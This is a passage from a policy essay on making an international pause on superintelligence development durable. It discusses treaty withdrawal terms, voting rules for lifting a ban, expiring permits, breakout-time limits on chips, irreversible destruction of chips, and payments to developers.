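A country can leave the agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the twelve months, the departing country must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

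It is hard to believe that a country leaving the agreement to build superintelligence would give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China would be even harder to believe, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

### Who has to win the next vote?

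Supporters of a pause have less to do if its opponents are the ones who must change the rules. One way to arrange this is to ban development until stated conditions are met. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

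If a ban lasts until a condition is met, its supporters don't have to defend a new date every few years. The argument is then about whether developers have met the condition, and somebody has to judge that. The draft's articles on revision and withdrawal don't name a condition or a judge, so even if most scientists thought it was time to lift the ban, the United States and China would both have to agree. If the condition turns out to be impossible to meet, as California's has been for fifty years, the ban could continue indefinitely.

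Requiring a large majority to lift the ban protects it from brief changes of mood. If each of five countries on a council independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to loosen the ban in a given year, three or more will want to in about 6 per cent of years, and all five will about once in 3,000 years. But requiring unanimity also makes it harder to tighten the ban. If each country has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a tighter ban when one is needed, all five will support it only 33 per cent of the time, while at least three will support it 94 per cent of the time.

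The natural rule would let a majority tighten the limit but require unanimity to loosen it. A majority reacting to a false alarm could then impose a restriction that a single country could preserve for decades. Scher and colleagues want careful review partly because overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions, and the thirty-day expiry offers some protection against that. A voting rule also cannot bind a country that leaves a treaty, as Japan did when it resumed commercial whaling.

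Legislators could instead make permits expire. The MIRI draft already requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and developers may use only approved methods. If the inspectors can't agree, the run doesn't happen. A law could extend this approach by giving every permit to train or operate a powerful model an end date. Developers, rather than supporters of a ban, would then have to keep winning renewals.

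Making permits expire unless the agency renews them reduces the burden of renewing a pause more than any other voting rule, because delay and deadlock help the pause's supporters. But companies would lobby the agency every time a permit came up for renewal, and it might start approving them automatically, as American states did with most of their sunset reviews. A slow or hostile agency could also block models that would do a lot of good. Expiring permits are useless for open weights, because the copies would still work after the permit lapsed.

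### Limits based on breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Negotiators chose how much time they wanted for a response, then set the limits to match. An AI agreement could do the same by setting limits that keep everyone at least a chosen amount of time away from building a dangerous model.

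In the simplest version, the number of chips a country may hold without supervision is

N = C / (r × B)

where C is the training compute a dangerous model would need, r is the number of operations one chip performs in a year, and B is the shortest acceptable breakout time in years. An H100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^22 operations a year. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP and the parties wanted three years' warning, the limit would be about 10,700 chips. If better methods then cut the compute needed threefold, the limit would fall to about 3,600.

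A limit like this mainly reduces the burden on inspectors. In Gan's game between two rivals, monitoring must become more intensive as the response window shrinks. If the parties kept breakout time constant, the same monitoring would still work. They could also choose which restrictions to accept, for example by keeping fewer chips in return for being allowed a more capable model.

Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and existing models help researchers build better ones, so the last part of the work may take much less time than the first. Negotiators who needed one year and feared their estimate was off by a factor of three would have to aim for three years. Each new estimate could also require governments to give up chips or models that people were already using. Even a good technical limit doesn't guarantee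 political support. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it.

### Restraint that is hard to undo

Supporters of a pause could also take some steps that are hard to reverse. If a government destroys equipment that takes ten years to replace, its successor cannot restart development by winning one vote. Opponents of the pause would then have to keep winning political support for years, much as its supporters usually do.

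Past arms treaties have led countries to destroy weapons and the facilities that produce them. Scher and colleagues note that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

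The easiest such step for an AI company is to delete the weights of its best model, but this achieves the least. The company can train the model again, more cheaply every year. Other developers would still have the best open-weight model. If that model is four months behind the best closed one, deleting every closed model sets the world back by only about four months. And nobody can prove that a company or government hasn't kept a secret copy.

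Getting rid of chips and the factories that make them would have a much larger effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. By the formula in Gan's game, a ten-year response window needs a tenth as much monitoring as a one-year window. A milder version, deciding not to build new chip plants, destroys nothing and leaves existing services running, but a later government that changed its mind would have to wait years for its first chips.

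The MIRI draft requires countries to destroy working chips only if they leave the agreement, because its drafters want people to keep using existing AI. They mention other ways to make leaving harder. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that enforce expiring permissions by shutting down unless several countries keep renewing their approval. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

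Governments would find these devices hard to accept. A government that relied on AI for its hospitals or its defence would be giving its main rival a way to turn that AI off, and hackers might learn to use it too. Destroying chips would also make a mistaken pause slow to reverse. If researchers showed after two years that advanced AI was safe, people might have to wait most of another decade for its benefits. Making a pause harder for a bad government to end also makes it harder for a good government to correct an error.

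### Paying so that people stop objecting

Harstad's work on forests suggests two ways to make payments for restraint more effective. The first is to earmark the money for something both parties value, such as schools, instead of letting the government choose how to spend it. The ruling party then benefits from the money even if it loses office. A party with an even chance of holding office later values a donor's unrestricted dollar at 57.5 cents, so earmarking works better if the party values a dollar spent on schools at more than that.

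The second remedy is to pay the lobby. A logging company or farm association can't be voted out, so it can expect to receive every payment for as long as the forest stands, and it values the donor's money in full. Once the lobby earns as much from conservation as from clearing, it has no reason to bribe the government, and it may even defend the forest.

For AI, the lobby would be the developers and the owners of data centres. Scher and colleagues would let governments buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. That could win over companies that would otherwise fight the pause. But voters may dislike paying some of the world's richest firms to comply, and new firms might buy chips just to qualify for the payments. The payments would also have to continue for as long as the owners could gain from breaking the pause.

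Lifland and colleagues' domestic pause would need less public money, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models. In the simplest version, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve models. They would keep their income and have less reason to oppose the pause. But this version reduces the risk least in Gan's model.
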